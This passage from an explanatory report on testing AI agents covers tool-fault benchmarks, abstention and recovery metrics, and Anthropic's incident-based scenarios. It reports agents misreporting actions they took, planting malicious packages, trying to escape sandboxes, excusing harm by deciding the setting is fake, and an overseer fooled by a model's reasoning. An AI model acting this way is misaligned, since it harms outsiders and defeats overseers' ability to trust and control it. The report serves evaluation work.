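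The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred. Two of Kraishan's four faults affected one tool, and in more than a quarter of the runs with those faults, the agent never called it. Such a run shouldn't count as a success. The tool's correct answer should also be something the agent couldn't guess, because otherwise an agent that ignored the tool looks the same as one that used it properly.

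Choosing realistic faults is harder. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories for Model Context Protocol tools. It recommends treating the result as a stress test rather than a certification, since public reports are a biased sample. They probably include too few silent faults, because people can only report faults they notice.

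### Agents that should have stopped

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair as asked, while the other has a single change to the request, the data or the tools, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. The pairs fall into eight categories, including missing details, high-stakes actions, tool failure and conflicting evidence.

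In the tool-failure category, a tool keeps returning an error and nothing can replace it. If the command to forward an email is broken but the agent can read the message and send it again, the task doesn't qualify, because the agent should use the workaround.

The conflicting-evidence category covers two situations. A tool's output can contradict the user, as when the user mentions a 2 p.m. meeting but the calendar shows it at 3 p.m. Two observations can also contradict each other, as when a file's metadata lists version 2024 but a registry lists 2025. In both cases, the agent should point out the discrepancy and ask about it rather than silently pick a side.

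If the task involves changing something, a program searches the record of tool calls for the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message declines or goes ahead. The agent passes only if both checks give the right result. If the user only wants information, GPT-5.4 alone decides. An agent fails if it halts without explanation or expresses doubts but acts anyway.

Seventeen models attempted each task once. The table shows the share of pairs that the newest tested model from each developer got right.

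| Model | All eight categories | Tool failure | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 54.4% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 41.1% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 33.0% | 16.7% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28% across all 17 models. Opus 4.7 had the highest score and GPT-5.1 the lowest, at 15.4%. Most models did better with tool failures, which come with an error message. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The ranking within a category is rough because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and a score of 40% on 30 pairs has a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%.

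The low scores for conflicting evidence came almost entirely from the cases with a conflict. Agents handled the ordinary versions correctly 43 percentage points more often. In 74% of the failed runs across the three categories where the problem appears only during the work, the agent had already read the decisive evidence and carried on regardless, so looking in more places wouldn't have helped.

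Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when they were asked for information. They correctly declined 58.5% of the time in the first case and 61.8% in the second. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

When agents should have declined, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't clearly decline, so the user might not learn that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), the agent took the critical action and then claimed it hadn't. A judge that read only the final message would have passed all 115, while the search of the tool calls caught 98. A similar check would have helped Advani's judges, which were often misled by confident wording.

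Counting pairs gives equal weight to stopping and acting, which may not suit a particular company. Opus 4.7 passed 79.0% of the cases where it should stop and 76.5% of those where it should act. Gemini 3 Flash passed 43.6% and 91.7%, respectively. If the same rates applied to 1,000 migrations, of which 20 fail, and every mistake on a sound migration was a needless stop, Opus 4.7 would catch about 16 failures and interrupt about 230 sound migrations. Gemini 3 Flash would catch about 9 and interrupt about 81. Opus 4.7 would be the better choice only if a missed failure did more than about 21 times as much harm as a needless stop.

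AgentAbstain also can't show whether an agent overreacts to harmless discrepancies. Its matched cases are fully consistent, so an agent that halted at every discrepancy could score perfectly on conflicting evidence. The database pair above is a harder test, and closer to the work an agent does, because both cases contain the suspicious 60 GB and the agent has to find out which case it is in.

### Agents that could have checked

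An agent can often settle a conflict without asking anyone. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in e-commerce tasks such as recommending a product or suggesting a topic. They recorded nine real workflows, gave each agent the record of the first steps as if it had carried them out itself, and then let it continue freely.

At one point in the record, the agent saw the correct value, an obvious failure, or a plausible wrong value. There were 167 such sets of three. In one, a user mostly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The correct value for the user's interest is "local sports", and the plausible wrong value is "blockchain". Every agent saw the same error after the same history, so none could avoid it by taking a different route.

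With the correct value, the ten models completed between 72% and 83% of tasks. With an obvious failure they completed 51% to 56%, and with a silent error 28% to 40%. Comparing the three versions shows how much of a model's loss comes from difficulty recovering from an error and how much from not noticing it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 76.5% to 50.7% when the failure was obvious and to 40.3% when it was silent. Most of its loss therefore came from difficulty recovering, and alerting it to every error would still have left it far below its normal score. GPT-5.5 lost about 19 points when the failure was obvious and a further 16 when it was silent.

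Models noticed between 21% and 34% of the silent errors. To count as noticing, an agent had to identify the anomaly and take some step to deal with it. The step often didn't help. In 58% of the runs where an agent noticed, the last value it got from the tool was still false.

The agents could have called the tool again, since the error was only in the record and a repeated call could return the correct value. Agents that noticed the error and called the tool again completed 66% of tasks, compared with 39% for those that noticed it but didn't call again. Some agents still made mistakes later, even with usable evidence. One recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

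Repeating the call was the right response in this test, but an agent shouldn't learn it as a general rule. With Yang and colleagues' faulty code executor, running the program again seemed to confirm the error. A good test would include both faults that disappear on a second call and faults that persist.

Agents noticed 34% of errors in which a number had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of those in which a category had become too broad or too narrow. An agent would notice a wrong category only if it remembered what else it knew about the user. Some errors didn't change the answer; for instance, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a 60-second threshold. A model judged that the false value would change the business result in 146 of the 167 sets, and agents did about as badly on those as on all 167.

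Zhang and colleagues also had three models consider, before using any tool result, whether it was trustworthy and needed checking. The models noticed more errors and repeated more tool calls, but completed only slightly more tasks, and Opus 4.8 completed no more. A test that measured only whether models noticed errors would have made this remedy look much more effective than it was.

### Faults that last and agents that vary

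ToolMaze, which Panthi and Abdelfattah used to test their contracts, varies how long a fault lasts. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *When Tools Fail*. They wrote 400 tasks and ran each without a fault and with four kinds of fault. The table shows how often agents recovered, averaged over nine models warned about tool failures.

| | Fault affects one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
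| Tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a wrong value | 28% | 18% |

Recovering from a permanent fault means switching to another tool or, where no other route exists, giving up properly. The test software knows every valid route in advance, so it can also measure wasted effort. If the shortest recovery takes c* calls and the agent succeeds after c calls, its recovery cost is

1 − c* / c

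An agent that makes 10 calls where 4 would do gets a penalty of 0.6, and an agent that fails gets a penalty of 1. The average penalty was above 0.7 when faults were permanent and silent. This measure penalises an agent that reaches the right answer by trying every tool, an approach that could be expensive or risky with real tools.

The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a temporary silent fault from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Zhu and colleagues also told agents how to recover, which may explain why their warning helped when Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no clear effect. Panthi and Abdelfattah similarly found that a list of other tools helped more than a warning. Because instructions can change the results this much, a developer should run such tests with the same instructions the agent will have in real use.

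Among six open models, larger ones were better at ordinary tasks but not much better at recovering. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in tasks completed without faults and about 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, particularly since they also differed in other ways.

Most of these tests ran each task once, although an agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) counts a task as reliable only if the agent succeeds on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of succeeding on all of them is pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten attempts. In Gupta's travel tasks, one agent succeeded on 87.5% of single attempts but succeeded on both of two attempts only 75% of the time.

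ReliabilityBench also rewords the request and makes tools fail at set rates. Rewording alone cut the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. The models are old and each task ran only twice per setting, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful because an agent that counts rows when asked to "move the records" should also count them when asked to "migrate the customer data".

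### What to score besides the final answer

An agent can keep the old database for a bad reason, such as running out of steps before deleting it. It can also handle the conflict well and then fail to tell anyone. A test of the migration should therefore record four things separately.

| Question | Evidence in the database test |
|---|---|
| Did the agent notice the conflict? | It treats 60 GB as a possible problem |
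| Did it check? | It counts rows over connections it has verified |
| Did it act correctly? | The old database still exists if rows are missing, and is gone if none are |
| Did it report what it found? | Its message gives the sizes and the row counts |

A program can answer the second and third questions from the tool calls and the final state of the databases. For the first and last, a person or a model usually has to read what the agent wrote. Kraishan's judge read runs with and without faults and wasn't told which were which. Kraishan needed the fault-free runs to measure the false alarms described earlier.

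Even a careful judge can make only coarse distinctions. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away, but a human and the model often disagreed on how to classify them. They agreed on 85.9% of cases when asked only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Biased reasoning is largely a matter of explaining things away, so it is especially hard to score from an agent's words.

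The judge's verdict also depends on whether it reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its overseers on the record of Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package. The overseer flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls, their results and the user's messages, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the overseer would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning. A tester can run the judge with and without the reasoning and have a person read the runs on which the verdicts differ.

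### When the agent is right that nothing is real

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how its models would behave in the incidents. The company has since built three simulated scenarios, based on these incidents and on those at other companies, and made them a standard part of its testing. Anthropic's automated auditor sets up each scenario and simulates everything the agent interacts with.

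In the first scenario, the agent has to find a flag in a security exercise, but the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second scenario, the agent faces ordinary programming and data work that it can't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

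| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the security exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it did severe harm in a third of the security runs. A developer that used only one of the scenarios would have got a misleading picture of these models. Anthropic is cautious about the models' exact ranking, which depends on details of the auditor.

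The third scenario simplifies part of an attack from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, which shows that the test can provoke the attack. Including a model that should fail is an easy way to check that a perfect score isn't just a result of a test that no model could fail.

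In every run of the security exercise where the agent did severe harm, it had said it believed something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the systems were real but the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only when they said the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

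Unlike in the real incidents, the agents were right, because the auditor had invented the whole situation. A model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and they may have read that way. An agent that notices such clues is reading the evidence correctly. But it may also be reasoning toward a convenient answer that happens to be true, and the two are hard to tell apart in this test.

Two agents can get the same score on a simulated test but do very different amounts of harm on a real system. Suppose each concludes that the test is fake in 60% of runs and does harm in half of those, so both do harm in 30% of test runs. The first has noticed real flaws in the simulation, and on a real system it would conclude "fake" only 1% of the time. The second concludes "fake" because the task is otherwise impossible, so it would do so just as often on a real system. If they again do harm in half of those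 cases, the first agent does real harm in 0.5% of runs and the second in 30%.

The rates could also be too high because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic suggests that either the flaws in its simulation or genuine bias could explain the newer models' results. It cites its system card, the report published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which found that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in a biased way, though much less than older models.

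The replays of real incidents avoid part of this problem, because the model reads evidence from real systems. But once a replay begins, another model usually simulates the tools.

A developer can test less dangerous behaviour in a real situation. The database test can run on ordinary servers with a real network connection, a person who answers questions and an old set of records that the company no longer needs. An agent that decides the database is simulated is then wrong, but the worst it can do is destroy those records. It could still suspect that the records are expendable, so the tester should also vary how old they look and check whether the agent deletes old-looking records more readily. A developer can't test attacks on strangers this way, because the test itself would harm them.
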